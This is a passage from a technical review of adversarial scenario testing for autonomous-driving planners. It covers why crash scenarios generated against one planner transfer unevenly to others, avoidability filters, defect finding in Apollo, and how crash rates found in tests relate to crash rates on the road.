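| ChatScene | 82.5 | 81.1 | 85.6 | 83.1 |

The scenarios from Learning-to-Collide and AdvSim's method have almost the same average, but the agents rank in opposite orders on the two sets. PPO looks safest on the first set and least safe on the second, so a developer who used only one of these generators could reach either conclusion, depending on which one they used.

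The differences are larger within individual types of situation. When two cars met at a junction without traffic lights, Learning-to-Collide made TD3 crash in every scenario, SAC in 75% and PPO in none. Under Adversarial Trajectory Optimization, most of PPO's crashes happened in lane changes and blocked lanes, where it crashed in 98% and 87% of scenarios. In the other six types, it crashed in about 11% on average, compared with 81% for SAC and 79% for TD3.

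ChatScene's own collision rates are much steadier, between 81% and 86%, which is evidence that its scenarios don't depend on the flaws of one agent. But in its scenarios with a left turn across oncoming traffic, PPO crashed in 52% of cases and SAC in 88%.

*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a scenario generator called SCENGE. A language model generates one dangerous road user, based on traffic rules and typical accidents. An optimiser then adjusts the paths of four background vehicles so that they crowd the ego vehicle and block its view. The optimiser needs a path for the ego vehicle, but the method description doesn't specify which agent drove it.

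Averaged over PPO, SAC and TD3 agents, SCENGE's collision rate was 82.0%, compared with 75.1% for ChatScene and 40.1% to 49.3% for SafeBench's four generators. Liu and colleagues argue that averaging over three agents shows that their scenarios are a "universal challenge" and don't just exploit one agent's flaws.

An average crash rate of 82% can't show how much the three agents' rates differed. Each agent could have crashed in 82% of the scenarios, or two could have crashed in every scenario and the third in 46%. The main results give only averages, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth. Reporting separate rates would require no extra experiments, because the researchers needed those rates to calculate the average.

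Even equal crash rates wouldn't be enough to show that the comparison is fair, since every agent crashes in a scenario with no escape. In one SCENGE example, a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction while one background vehicle fills the next lane and another blocks the view. Liu and colleagues write that these interactions "prevent the ego vehicle from executing a safe evasive action".

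Liu and colleagues also tested LMDrive, a camera-and-lidar planner built on a language model. Its driving score fell from 87.7 out of 100 on routes without other traffic to 83.7 with one adversary and 80.4 in the full scenarios. It still completed about 90% of its routes. The reported spreads are 2.4 points for the empty routes and 5.5 for the full scenarios, so the 7.3-point drop between them is not very clear, and some of it may come from adding traffic of any kind. The effect looks much milder than the one on the three reinforcement-learned agents, although driving scores and collision rates are different measures.

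A real vehicle did worse in closed-road tests that recreated two scenarios and ran each 15 times. It failed to react in time to the pedestrian in 11 runs and to an accelerating scooter in 9. This shows that the danger isn't limited to simulated agents, though two scenarios are too few to support a claim about planners in general.

### Planners fail in different situations

Planners also have different weaknesses in scenarios that were not found by adversarial search. In *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards*, Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues (2025) ran eight planners in CARLA on the same predefined scenarios. The driving score, which has a maximum of 100, is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations.

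The table shows five of the planners. PDM-Lite is rule-based, CaRL was trained by reinforcement learning, and PlanT 2.0 was trained by imitation learning. All three receive the true state of the simulation, while TF++ uses a camera and lidar.

| Situation | PDM-Lite | TF++ | CaRL | PlanT 2.0 | Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a parking space | 100.0 | 84.7 | 51.9 | 100.0 | 0.8 |
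| Left turn at traffic lights | 92.4 | 92.9 | 18.0 | 87.9 | 90.4 |
| Hazard at the side of the lane | 8.2 | 25.8 | 46.5 | 12.5 | 92.0 |
| Average over all scenario types | 53.1 | 55.9 | 42.8 | 53.0 | 29.8 |

These results let us repeat the example of planners A and B with real planners. Across the seven scenario types that involve avoiding obstacles, PDM-Lite averages 35.9 and Diffusion Planner 23.8. On the three of these types where PDM-Lite did worst, it averages 17.4 and Diffusion Planner 43.0. On the three where Diffusion Planner did worst, it averages 5.9 and PDM-Lite 36.5. A benchmark built from either planner's worst types would therefore rank the other planner higher.

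The exact scores need some caution because Atasever and colleagues report no margins of error. They also ran Diffusion Planner in CARLA with a network trained on nuPlan data, so some of its failures may come from the change of simulator.

Some situations are hard for every planner. When an oncoming vehicle ran a red light, none of the eight scored above 33. A test made of such scenarios would reveal a common weakness, but it might not separate the planners well.

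nuPlan's Test14-hard, a set of difficult scenarios, may favour some planners in the same way. By one unconfirmed account, it consists of the scenarios on which the rule-based PDM-Closed scored worst. If that is right, PDM-Closed starts at a disadvantage, and so may hybrid planners that build on it. A learned planner could overtake PDM-Closed on this set without being any better overall. Comparisons between two learned planners would be less affected, but they would still favour the one whose failures have less in common with PDM-Closed's.

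### When the adversary adapts to each planner

Researchers can attack every planner with the same method instead of using a fixed test set. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (Pal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this with two closely related planners, Diffusion Planner and the paper's own SSDS-DP. SSDS-DP combines scene information with the planned paths differently from Diffusion Planner.

The researchers use a diffusion model of traffic to control one nearby vehicle. At each step, they steer the model towards a chosen behaviour. To produce a cut-in, for example, they penalise the vehicle's distance from the centre of the ego vehicle's lane:

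$$E_{\text{cut-in}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \big(y_k - c_k\big)^2$$

Here $y_k$ is the vehicle's sideways position at step $k$ of its planned path, and $c_k$ is the position of the lane's centreline. A second penalty makes the vehicle brake. The model keeps generating new motion as the ego vehicle drives, so the attack adapts to whichever planner is in control.

They tested a combination of cutting in and braking on 25 scenes.

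| | Diffusion Planner | SSDS-DP |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score without the adversary | 80.49 | 84.65 |
| Driving score with the adversary | 67.29 | 53.96 |
| At-fault collisions without the adversary | 4% | 4% |
| At-fault collisions with the adversary | 23% | 26% |
| Safe time to collision without the adversary | 91% | 96% |
| Safe time to collision with the adversary | 87% | 70% |

SSDS-DP did better than Diffusion Planner in normal driving on these scenes, but it lost 30.7 points under attack, while Diffusion Planner lost 13.2. Pal and colleagues conclude that a better benchmark score doesn't guarantee robustness.

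The difference in collisions is three percentage points, which is less than one of the 25 scenes. SSDS-DP's larger loss is clearer in near misses, since it kept a safe time to collision much less often under attack. In the researchers' examples, Diffusion Planner braked earlier and harder, and neither planner tried to steer around the danger.

It is also doubtful that SSDS-DP is the better planner in normal driving. Pal and colleagues compared the same two trained versions on six standard nuPlan tests and acknowledge that there is no clear winner, since each planner won three. The reversal in ranking under attack therefore depends on SSDS-DP's lead of about four points on the 25 selected scenes.

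The researchers chose those scenes by hand from 1,118 candidates, because each attack needs a suitable vehicle nearby. They fixed the criteria before testing either planner, which helps limit selection bias, but they concede that some unintentional bias could remain. Most of the scenes involve following another vehicle or driving fast, so a planner that is weak in those situations would do worse here than in a broader sample.

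When an attack adapts to each planner, no planner benefits from facing scenarios generated against a different one, but the attack can still be stronger against some planners than others. The adversary here uses a diffusion model closely related to both planners. AdvDiffuser's results suggested that attacks are stronger when the planner resembles the attacker's model, so a rule-based planner might face a weaker attack from the same adversary.

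### Building a fairer shared test

Little direct evidence shows which remedies work, but the examples above suggest some improvements. Xu and colleagues recommend combining several types of scenario and several generators. This prevents the quirks of one generator from deciding the ranking. It helps less if the generators all search against the same surrogate, because the combined set may still focus too heavily on that surrogate's weaknesses.

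Pooling failures from several source planners deals with that problem more directly. In the first example, A and B tie on the 170 scenarios in which at least one of them fails. But the pooled set is still unfair to A and B if a new planner joins the comparison. Suppose planner C also fails in 100 of the original 1,000 scenarios, independently of A and B. It would fail in about 17 of the 170 and pass 90%, while A and B would each pass 41%.

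One solution is to choose the scenarios without using any of the planners that will be ranked. If there are too few planners for that, researchers can score each planner only on scenarios that came from the others. They would then test A on scenarios made from B's failures and B on scenarios made from A's, and both would pass 70%.

A planner held out of a benchmark's construction can still score worse if it resembles one whose failures were used to build it. Given the overlaps in Challenger, a benchmark made from SparseDrive's failures would rank UniAD well above DiffusionDrive, even though neither contributed to it. The source planners should therefore come from different families, ideally including a rule-based one.

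Retrained planners need particular care, because they differ from the original but share much of its behaviour. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, train an adversary against a frozen reference planner and then retrain the planner against that adversary. Their training objective compares the two planners under the same attacks:

$$\Delta = U(\text{reference}) - U(\text{retrained})$$

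Here $U$ rewards progress and penalises collisions and other safety problems, so a negative $\Delta$ means the retrained planner did better. But the adversary learned to lower the reference's score in particular, so the retrained planner could score better just by driving differently, as in the KING experiment. Nie and colleagues limit this by keeping the retrained planner close to the reference. The comparison is useful for training, but a fair test of the two planners would need a new adversary trained against each, or scenarios from planners that played no part in the training.

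Researchers should publish the source of every scenario, including the planner and version used in the search, any surrogate, and the rule for keeping or discarding scenarios. Reporting results separately for each source would show whether a planner does badly on scenarios from every source or only on those generated using a closely related planner.

SafeBench ran the four basic agents on all 3,140 scenarios to select which ones to keep. Publishing each agent's collision rate on the full set, including the discarded scenarios, would show how much the selection changed the ranking, without new simulations.

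When the search takes little compute, researchers can also attack each planner directly, using the same controls as in a transfer test, and report the results beside those from the shared set. Liu and colleagues found that AdvSim's method took 0.06 GPU-hours per scenario in CARLA, so 800 scenarios for a new agent would take about 48 GPU-hours.

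## Why does a scenario break one planner and spare another?

Most papers on transfer report how often it happens but explain why in only a sentence or two. They usually suggest timing, scenarios in which failure is unavoidable, similarity between planners, or the strength of the planner that the search attacked. Few experiments test these explanations directly, but some arithmetic and a close reading of the published tables can rule out the bolder claims.

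### Timing

Suppose a car crosses the ego vehicle's lane on a fixed path and blocks a point 40 metres ahead from 4.0 to 4.6 seconds. The ego vehicle is 4.5 metres long and drives at a constant speed $v$, so its front reaches the point after $40/v$ seconds and its rear leaves it after $44.5/v$ seconds. The cars collide if the ego vehicle is at the point at any moment while the other car blocks it, which requires

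$$\frac{40}{4.6} < v < \frac{44.5}{4.0}$$

A planner crashes in this scenario if it drives at about 8.7 to 11.1 metres per second. A source planner that drives at 10 metres per second is within that range. A target planner that drives at 8 metres per second arrives at 5.0 seconds and passes behind the car, even if it never detects the car.

A reactive adversary can hit planners over a wider range of speeds. Suppose the crossing car can arrive up to half a second earlier or later, depending on what the ego vehicle does. The dangerous range of ego speeds then doubles in width, to between 7.8 and 12.7 metres per second. A crossing car that starts 40 metres from the crossing point at 10 metres per second needs to brake at only about 0.5 metres per second squared to arrive half a second late.

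| Ego speed (m/s) | Ego vehicle is at the point | Car on a fixed path | Car that can shift by 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5.7 to 6.4 s | passes behind | passes behind |
| 8 | 5.0 to 5.6 s | passes behind | collides |
| 10 | 4.0 to 4.5 s | collides | collides |
| 12 | 3.3 to 3.7 s | passes in front | collides |
| 13 | 3.1 to 3.4 s | passes in front | passes in front |

The adversary still has to respond sensibly to a planner that was not used in its training. Ding and colleagues doubt that it will if the new ego vehicle takes an unfamiliar route, but they give this as an illustration and did not test it. Xiao and colleagues came closer to a test by running their trained adversary, without retraining it, on traffic from two other datasets, one of which covers roundabouts. It still caused collisions that a reference driver would have avoided, though these made up a smaller share of its collisions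 at roundabouts. Like their other attribution rates, this share doesn't show how often the adversary failed to hit the ego vehicle.

Whether a scenario transfers also depends on how narrowly the source planner crashed. With the crossing car on its fixed path, a planner driving at 9 metres per second reaches the crossing point just before the car clears it, and would avoid the crash by driving about 0.3 metres per second slower. A planner driving at 10 metres per second would have to drive 1.3 metres per second slower. A search that stops as soon as it finds a collision may therefore produce scenarios that a slightly different planner escapes. Demontis and colleagues describe a similar effect in classifiers, where attacks that cause a confident mistake transfer better than attacks that barely cause one. The driving papers don't compare narrow crashes with less narrow ones.

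*AdvSim* provides indirect evidence that timing matters. The direct attack on P3 raised its collision rate by 3.1 percentage points within the first three seconds of the plan and by 23.5 points within five seconds. Most of the added crashes came after three seconds, when cars driven by two planners at speeds differing by 1 metre per second would already be over 3 metres apart. Most of PLT's added crashes also came after three seconds, but about 40% of NMP's came earlier.

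Other crashes depend on a planner's decisions. In one of AdvSim's examples, P3 changes lane to avoid a reversing bus, and another vehicle hits it from behind. A planner that stopped behind the bus would never encounter that vehicle, even if its speed otherwise matched P3's. In a second example, IL avoids a fast car that is changing lane behind it but runs into the vehicle in front.

Researchers could test whether the target avoided a crash because of timing or because of its decisions by replaying each scenario several times, shifting the adversary's motion by different amounts of up to a few tenths of a second. If the target crashes in any of these replays, the source and target share the weakness and the original replay was only mistimed. If it never crashes, it can probably handle the situation. Extra replays give the target more chances to crash by accident, so the researchers would need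 to shift the unoptimised traffic by the same amounts as a control.

### When no planner could have avoided the crash

Suppose now that the ego vehicle approaches the same point at 10 metres per second, takes 1 second to react, and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The outcome depends on when the crossing car becomes visible:

- If the car is visible from 1.5 seconds, the ego vehicle starts braking at 25 metres and stops at 37.5 metres, just short of the crossing point.
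- If it is visible from 2.0 seconds, the ego vehicle starts braking at 30 metres, reaches the point at about 4.4 seconds and collides. Braking at 8 metres per second squared would have stopped it at about 36 metres.
- If it is visible only from 3.5 seconds, even a planner that brakes immediately at 8 metres per second squared reaches the point at about 4.2 seconds and collides.

In the last case, no planner that approaches at this speed can avoid a collision by braking. If there is also no room to swerve, the scenario transfers perfectly between all such planners and reveals little about how they plan.

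A modest number of these scenarios can inflate a transfer rate. If a share $u$ of the source planner's crashes would happen to any planner, and the target crashes in a share $r$ of the rest, the measured rate is

$$u + (1-u)\,r$$

Seyam and colleagues rejected 15% of their attacks as unavoidable. If they had kept them in a transfer test, and the target planner had crashed in 20% of the avoidable attacks, the measured transfer rate would have been 32%. With half of the attacks unavoidable, it would have been 60%. None of the transfer experiments in the earlier sections has published rates both with and without unavoidable attacks, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown.

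### Four filters can disagree about one scenario

Whether a crash counts as avoidable depends on what the filter assumes about the ego vehicle. The next table applies several assumptions to the case where the crossing car becomes visible at 2.0 seconds. The verdicts are calculated for this example and assume that the brakes take full effect at once.

| Filter | Assumed response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
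| Fixed braking limits | Brakes at 4 m/s² after 1 s | Unavoidable |
| Reference driver in CARS | Brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.75 s | Avoidable, stops at about 36 m |
| Safe recorded path | Follows a human who drove at 8 m/s | Avoidable, passes behind |
| Counterfactual replay | Rewinds 2 s from the crash and brakes immediately at 4 m/s² | Avoidable, stops at about 36 m |

*AdvSim* keeps the human driver's recorded path free of collisions, but a planner may not be able to reach that path by the time it detects the danger. In the example, a human already driving at 8 metres per second gets through, but that path doesn't help a planner travelling at 10 metres per second when the car appears.

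A computed escape path starts from the ego vehicle's own position. Rempe et al. and Seyam et al. both know everything the attacker will do when they search for a path that avoids it. A planner on the road has to act without that knowledge. Seyam et al. keep the ego vehicle on its course for 1 second before letting it react. If that second runs from the start of the clip, the escape in the crossing example could begin at 1.0 seconds, one second before the car is visible.

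Zeng and colleagues avoid this problem by starting the delay when the attack becomes observable and then checking whether braking in the lane is enough to avoid a collision. This check is useful in a transfer test because it identifies crashes that can't be blamed on an impossible scenario. The simple reactive planner failed in 8 of the 100 CommonRoad scenarios, and 7 of those failures were at-fault collisions that the braking response avoids.

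Counterfactual replay reruns a crash under changed conditions to find out what would have prevented it. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) rewinds the simulation to 2 seconds before the collision and runs it again, either with different settings for the same planner or with a generic safe driving policy. This separates crashes that retuning would prevent, crashes that only safer driving in general would prevent, and crashes that nothing in the test prevents. It is the most informative of the filters for transfer, because a crash that disappears when the planner's settings change is a likely candidate for one that another planner would avoid. The paper did not check that prediction, since it tested only one planner, based on the Intelligent Driver Model.

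The 2-second limit can hide a different kind of mistake. A planner that approaches a blind junction too fast may already be unable to avoid a crash at the point where the simulation restarts, so the crash would count as unavoidable in the replay. A planner that slows down for blind junctions would not get into that position. Discarding the scenario therefore leaves a real difference between the two planners out of the comparison.

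A yes-or-no filter also treats a scenario with one narrow escape route the same as one with hundreds of routes. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) grades scenarios by enumerating the paths open to the ego vehicle and recording the percentage that are unsafe. The researchers attacked a car driven by the Intelligent Driver Model from 70 starting situations, using nine combinations of attack mode and limits on the attacker's steering and acceleration. The car crashed in 208 of the 630 runs. On a combined difficulty score, the hardest attack reached 3.95 and the hardest scene from recorded highway traffic reached 3.22, though the recorded scenes were slightly harder on average.

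The share of available paths that are unsafe gives a baseline for transfer rates. If 90% of the paths are unsafe, a planner that picked among them at random would crash 90% of the time. A high crash rate for the target planner in such a scenario would not be evidence that it shares a weakness with the source planner.

### What kind of similarity matters?

Researchers often attribute transfer to weaknesses the planners share, as *Challenger* does for end-to-end planners, without testing where those weaknesses come from. Planners can resemble each other in architecture, training data and driving style, and published experiments rarely change one of these while holding the others fixed.

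Shared training data is not enough to produce strong transfer. The supplement to *AdvSim* describes training on all of the dataset's training logs, yet scenarios generated against a different planner kept at most about half of their effect on NMP, PLT and P3, and some kept none. Sharing an architecture as well does not guarantee strong transfer. In the KING experiment, a planner with the same architecture as the original, changed only by further training on ordinary traffic, avoided crashing in 43% of the scenarios that had crashed the original.

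Some evidence suggests that architecture matters. Failures in *Challenger* overlapped mainly within two pairs of planners, and in *AdvDiffuser*, AdvSim's search method transferred better between two learned planners than from a rule-based planner to either of them. But both learned planners were neural traffic models, so they probably shared more than their architecture, and they may also drive more like each other than like a planner that follows a lane graph. The pixel patterns that Bouzidi and colleagues tested also transferred better within one family of planners than between families, but they are a poor guide to dangerous traffic.

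Similarity also makes it hard to explain why transfer can be lopsided. The similarity between P3 and PLT is the same in both directions, but P3's scenarios kept about 52% of their effect when used on PLT, while PLT's kept about 20% when used on P3. The gap is roughly two standard errors, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. If the gap is real, something besides similarity must differ between the two sets of scenarios.

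When the adversary follows a fixed path, driving style may matter more than the planner's internal design. In the crossing example, two copies of the same rule-based planner get opposite results when one is set to cruise at 10 metres per second and the other at 8. A neural network and a hand-written planner would both crash if they approached at 10 metres per second and reacted after a second. This is conjecture, but it would be easy to test. A researcher could run one rule-based planner at several cruising speeds, measure how quickly transfer falls as the difference in speed grows, and compare that drop with the effect of changing only the architecture or only the training data.

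### Gradient alignment and surrogate complexity

Research on classifiers has a more precise idea of similarity. The gradient of a model's loss, or failure score, gives the rate at which that score rises as each number in the input changes. Demontis and colleagues consider an attack that makes a small change of fixed size in the direction that raises the source model's loss fastest. They divide the resulting increase in the target's loss by the increase that a direct attack of the same size would cause. If the loss is roughly linear over such a small change, the ratio is

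$$R = \frac{g_s \cdot g_t}{\lVert g_s \rVert\,\lVert g_t \rVert}$$

Here $g_s$ and $g_t$ are the gradients for the source and the target, and $R$, the gradient alignment, is the cosine of the angle between them. It equals 1 when the same small change raises both models' losses fastest, 0 when the change that raises the source's loss fastest has no first-order effect on the target's, and −1 when any small change that raises one loss lowers the other. $R$ is similar to the share of the effect retained, but it measures a rise in the loss rather than in the failure rate.

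The crossing car shows how the alignment between two planners could be negative. One planner drives at 8 metres per second and the other at 12, and both miss the car, which follows a fixed path. Delaying the car brings it closer to hitting the slower planner and takes it further from the faster one. If the search can change only the car's arrival time, the alignment is −1, and an attack on either planner makes the other safer.

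Surrogate complexity is how closely the source model can fit its training data. Developers control it with settings such as regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small. A complex model can have an irregular loss, and an attack may exploit an irregularity that exists only in that model. Demontis and colleagues illustrate this with an attack that fails even against a classifier of the same type trained on different data. A simpler model has a smoother loss, so the search is more likely to find a weakness that other models share.

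They measure this irregularity by training the surrogate repeatedly on different data samples and calculating the variance of its loss at the same attack point. They also warn against comparing complexity between different learning algorithms. We can reasonably call one neural network simpler than another that differs only in its regularisation, but this theory gives no way to rank a neural network against a decision tree.

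In one experiment, Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten eights from nines, using 5,900 images for the targets and a different 5,900 for the surrogates. They used a simple and a complex version of each type of classifier and repeated the procedure ten times. Other experiments used Android malware and photographs of faces. Across their experiments, better-aligned surrogates produced more successful attacks, and simpler surrogates usually did better than complex ones.

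None of the driving papers discussed here reports gradient alignment between two planners or varies a source planner's complexity to see how transfer changes. Seyam and colleagues come closest. Before using their surrogates, they calculated how the attacker's distance from the ego vehicle's path changes with its steering and acceleration. They confirmed that these gradients were finite and similar in size across scenes for both planners, but did not compare their directions.

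The angle between the two surrogates' gradients is easy to calculate without rendering, because both surrogates take the same description of a scene and both attacks adjust the same steering and acceleration commands. A researcher could then check whether the scenes where the gradients align most closely are also the ones in which an attack on SparseDrive makes DiffusionDrive crash. To study complexity, the researcher would have to train the same planner with several levels of regularisation and run a separate search against each version.

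Alignment may still predict little for driving. The formula assumes small changes, whereas a driving search can move a car by several metres. Planners also switch abruptly between options, such as braking and changing lane, and the gradient can be useless at those switches. Before they could calculate gradients, Seyam and colleagues had to soften the step in which DiffusionDrive picks one of its candidate paths. Alignment alone also cannot explain the lopsided result for P3 and PLT, because the cosine is the same in both directions.

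### Do scenarios from a stronger planner transfer better?

Wang, Pun and colleagues link the success of P3's scenarios to P3's robustness, which they judge by its low collision rate on the unaltered scenes. This is plausible because a search against a planner with few obvious flaws can't rely on a mistake peculiar to that planner and has to create a situation that is dangerous for almost any planner.

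However, P3 was robust only in ordinary traffic. Under direct attack, it crashed about as often as PLT (32.0% versus 31.6%). The pattern also does not hold below the top-ranked planner. PLT had a lower baseline than NMP, so its scenarios should have transferred better, but NMP's transferred better to both IL and P3. Those differences are small enough to be chance, so the evidence for the hypothesis comes mostly from one of the four source planners.

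P3's advantage nearly disappears when plans are judged by their distance from the human driver's position after five seconds. These distances, in metres, come from the supplement and exclude the direct attacks.

| Source | Target: IL | Target: NMP | Target: PLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 8.74 | 9.31 | 5.10 |
| IL | – | 10.52 | 5.20 |
| NMP | 8.41 | – | 5.21 |
| PLT | 8.00 | 9.91 | – |
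| P3 | 8.37 | 10.76 | 5.23 |

P3's scenarios affect NMP and PLT the most, but only by margins of 24 and 2 centimetres. IL's plans ended up closer to the human's position on all three borrowed sets than on the unaltered scenes. Collisions matter more than distance for safety, so this does not refute the claim, but it suggests that P3's scenarios do not disrupt other planners' driving in general.

In *AdvDiffuser*, scenarios generated with AdvSim's search method transferred less well to each learned planner from the rule-based planner than from the other learned planner. This is a counterexample to the idea that stronger planners make better sources, because the rule-based planner crashed least often under attack. Similarity between planners, or something correlated with it, seems to have mattered more than strength in this case.

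A weak source planner can even help find a strong planner's failures. A good agent fails so rarely that a search gets almost no signal. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) describes a method that learns what failures look like from related but less robust agents and uses this to choose test situations for the strong one. In humanoid control and simulated driving, it found failures in minutes to hours, compared with days for standard testing. This does not directly contradict the claim about P3, because the weaker agents were related to the agent under test and the method needs only a rough guide to where failures occur.

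The rival explanation is that P3's scenarios are harder. A search against a planner that copes well may have to block more safe paths before it finds a crash, which makes the scene more dangerous for any planner. P3 would then matter only because it forced the search to produce harder scenarios, and a developer could get the same benefit by generating harder scenarios directly.

AdvSim's retraining results show that the scenarios made against P3 were at least not impossible to drive safely. After training on attacks, PLT crashed in 15.1% of them, down from 22.2%. Retrained P3 improved much less on the scenarios made against PLT. Its crash rate fell from 13.1% to 10.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. PLT may have learned to handle a weakness that it shares with P3, or it may just have started to drive differently, as the retrained planner did in the KING experiment.

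Matching scenarios for difficulty would separate the two explanations. Researchers would score every scenario without using any of the tested planners, for instance by the percentage of available paths that are unsafe or by the braking needed to avoid a crash. They would then pair each scenario made against P3 with an equally difficult one made against a weaker planner, and run the same target planners on both. Equal crash rates would mean that difficulty explains P3's advantage, while a higher rate on P3's scenarios would mean that the planner's strength has a separate effect. AdvSim's 409 scenes would probably be too few, since many would have no match.

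Experiments should also vary the source planner's strength while keeping its architecture fixed. Wang, Pun and colleagues had two suitable planners, the original P3 and a retrained version that crashed less often in both ordinary traffic and the adversarial scenes, but they used the retrained version only as a target. Generating new scenarios against each version, then running PLT and NMP on both sets, would show whether a stronger P3 is also a better source. Matching the two sets for difficulty would show why.

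## What can planner-specific adversarial tests say about safety?

A scenario fitted to one planner is often much less effective against another, so it is a poor basis for comparing planners. But the close fit is useful to the first planner's developers.

A single reproducible crash proves that a planner has a defect if a competent driver could have avoided it. The developers don't need to know whether other planners would also crash, or how often the situation occurs on the road. Searching against the planner also finds failures that a shared set of scenarios would miss. In AdvSim's table, for example, NMP crashed far more often in the scenarios made against it than in those made against any other system.

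### From 520 failures to 15 defects

*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the planner in Baidu Apollo 7.0, an open-source system for driving without human supervision under defined conditions. The planner assigns each moment to one of 14 types of situation, such as following a lane or turning right at traffic lights, and runs a different sequence of steps for each. The researchers read the code and listed the 80 permitted transitions between these types, including those where the type stays the same. They could test 30 of them, partly because the simulator's maps lacked some of the information Apollo needs.

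They combined the transitions with the behaviour of one other car, which cut in, braked or accelerated from one of eight positions around the ego vehicle. This gave 712 starting scenarios. A genetic algorithm then varied the other car's behaviour by repeatedly altering scenarios at random and keeping the most promising ones. It scored each scenario by the distance between the cars and by how far the ego vehicle strayed from the centre and direction of its lane.

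Apollo failed 520 of the resulting 20,635 test cases. A failure was a collision, standing still for too long, or not completing the task, for example because of an emergency stop. At most 113 of the failures were collisions. Kim and colleagues sorted the failures into 156 groups using Apollo's internal messages and the simulator's records, then traced the groups by hand to 15 root causes, 14 of them previously unknown.

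The number of failures a defect causes is a poor measure of how serious it is. One defect, which left Apollo unable to complete turns at junctions, caused 88 failures. Another caused only two, but in both Apollo hit a stopped car. Apollo detected the car reliably from about 20 metres away, and the researchers estimate that it could have stopped in about 6.5 metres. The part of the planner that smooths the path for comfort prevented Apollo from braking at full strength.

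Some of the defects are unlikely to appear in a test made for another planner. For example, Apollo does not move into the next lane if the distance between the lane centres exceeds the average lane width plus 0.3 metres. On one road the limit was 3.8 metres and the measured distance was 3.88, so Apollo never changed lane and could not make its turn. A planner without this rule might drive the same route easily.

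Kim and colleagues patched four of the 15 defects. The failures disappeared and later tests showed no apparent side effects, which supports their diagnosis of those four defects. They judged most of the others harder to fix because changing the path optimisation could break scenarios that Apollo already handled well.

### What a pass leaves open

A planner that completes the route that Apollo failed probably lacks Apollo's lane-width rule, but it could have a different, equally damaging rule that nobody has searched for.

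A direct search that finds nothing is better evidence, but the search may have been a poor one. In a nine-hour comparison, random testing found 4 defects in Apollo, while the full SafePlanner method found 10. Random testing found all 4 in the first three hours, so a tester who relied on it could have wrongly concluded from the next six hours that no defects remained.

Code coverage, the share of the program that the tests run, can reveal some of what they missed. SafePlanner's tests ran 83.63% of the functions that Kim and colleagues considered in scope and 63.22% of the decisions. When Apollo turns right at traffic lights, it is supposed to creep forward before entering the junction. In the tests, its speed was always above the threshold for skipping this stage, so a defect there would have gone unnoticed. Even full coverage wouldn't prove that there are no defects, since the same line of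 code can work at one speed and fail at another.

A search can also keep returning to one kind of crash. *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2020) criticises methods that look only for the worst case, because a robustness test needs a variety of dangerous patterns. *Safety Performance Boundary Identification of Highly Automated Vehicles* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) points out that a step-by-step search can settle on a local optimum, where every small change makes the scenario less dangerous even though more dangerous ones exist elsewhere.

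They instead map the boundary between safe and dangerous scenarios by training a small neural network to predict how close a planner will come to a collision. They run extra simulations where the predictions are poor or the outcome changes sharply. For the Intelligent Driver Model in a line of three cars, training the network required simulating only 4% of the scenarios. The resulting boundary captured 97.42% of the collision scenarios and wrongly included 0.29% of the safe ones.

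A map like this gives much more information than a list of crashes, but only about the planner it describes and the settings it includes. It also takes more work to build as the number of settings grows. Six settings with ten values each give a million combinations.

Developers can test the search by giving it a planner with known defects. For Apollo, they could undo the four patches and check whether a new search finds those defects again. If it missed two of them, its failure to find any defects in the patched version would be weak evidence of safety. Even if it found all four, it might miss defects of a different kind.

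### Crash rates in tests and on the road

Adversarial tests make rare situations common, so their crash rate does not estimate the crash rate on the road. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) simulated the same car in ordinary and adversarial traffic, in tests of 400 metres each. The car crashed about once in 6.3 million tests in ordinary traffic and once in 312 in adversarial traffic, or roughly 20,000 times as often.

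Importance sampling is a statistical method for recovering the ordinary rate from tests like these. It gives each crash a weight, which is the probability of the scenario in ordinary traffic divided by its probability in the test. With $n$ tests, the estimated crash rate is

$$\hat{P}(\text{crash}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the scenario in test $i$, and $I_i$ is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. The scenario's probability is $p(x_i)$ in ordinary traffic and $q(x_i)$ in the test.

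Suppose planner B crashes in just one situation, which occurs once in 100,000 drives. Tests designed around planner A's weaknesses have no reason to include this situation more often. The probability that 1,000 such tests miss it is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.99$$

Tests designed for planner B could include the situation in one test out of ten. Each crash would then have a weight of 1/100,000 divided by 1/10, or 1/10,000. About 100 of the 1,000 tests would end in a crash, so the estimated crash rate would be 100 × 1/10,000 ÷ 1,000, or one in 100,000, which is the true rate.

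| | Tests designed for A | Tests designed for B |
|---|---|---|
| How often B's dangerous situation appears | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Expected crashes in 1,000 tests | 0.01 | 100 |
| Weight of each crash | about 1 | 1/10,000 |
| Most likely estimate of B's crash rate | 0 | about 1 in 100,000 |

With the tests designed for B, the standard error is about 9% of the estimate. Reaching the same precision with ordinary driving would take about 11 million drives.

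The tests designed for A are also correct on average, but a developer who runs them once will almost certainly get a misleading estimate. About 99 times out of 100 the estimate is zero, and the rest of the time it is about one in 1,000, which is 100 times too high. If 1,000 tests of this kind produce no crashes, the developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 in 1,000.

Most adversarial searches, including those in *AdvSim* and *KING*, don't produce the probabilities that these weights require, because they look for a damaging path within certain limits instead of sampling paths from a known distribution. A developer can use the crashes to find defects, but can't convert the crash rate in the tests into a crash rate per mile.

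### Choosing tests with a surrogate planner

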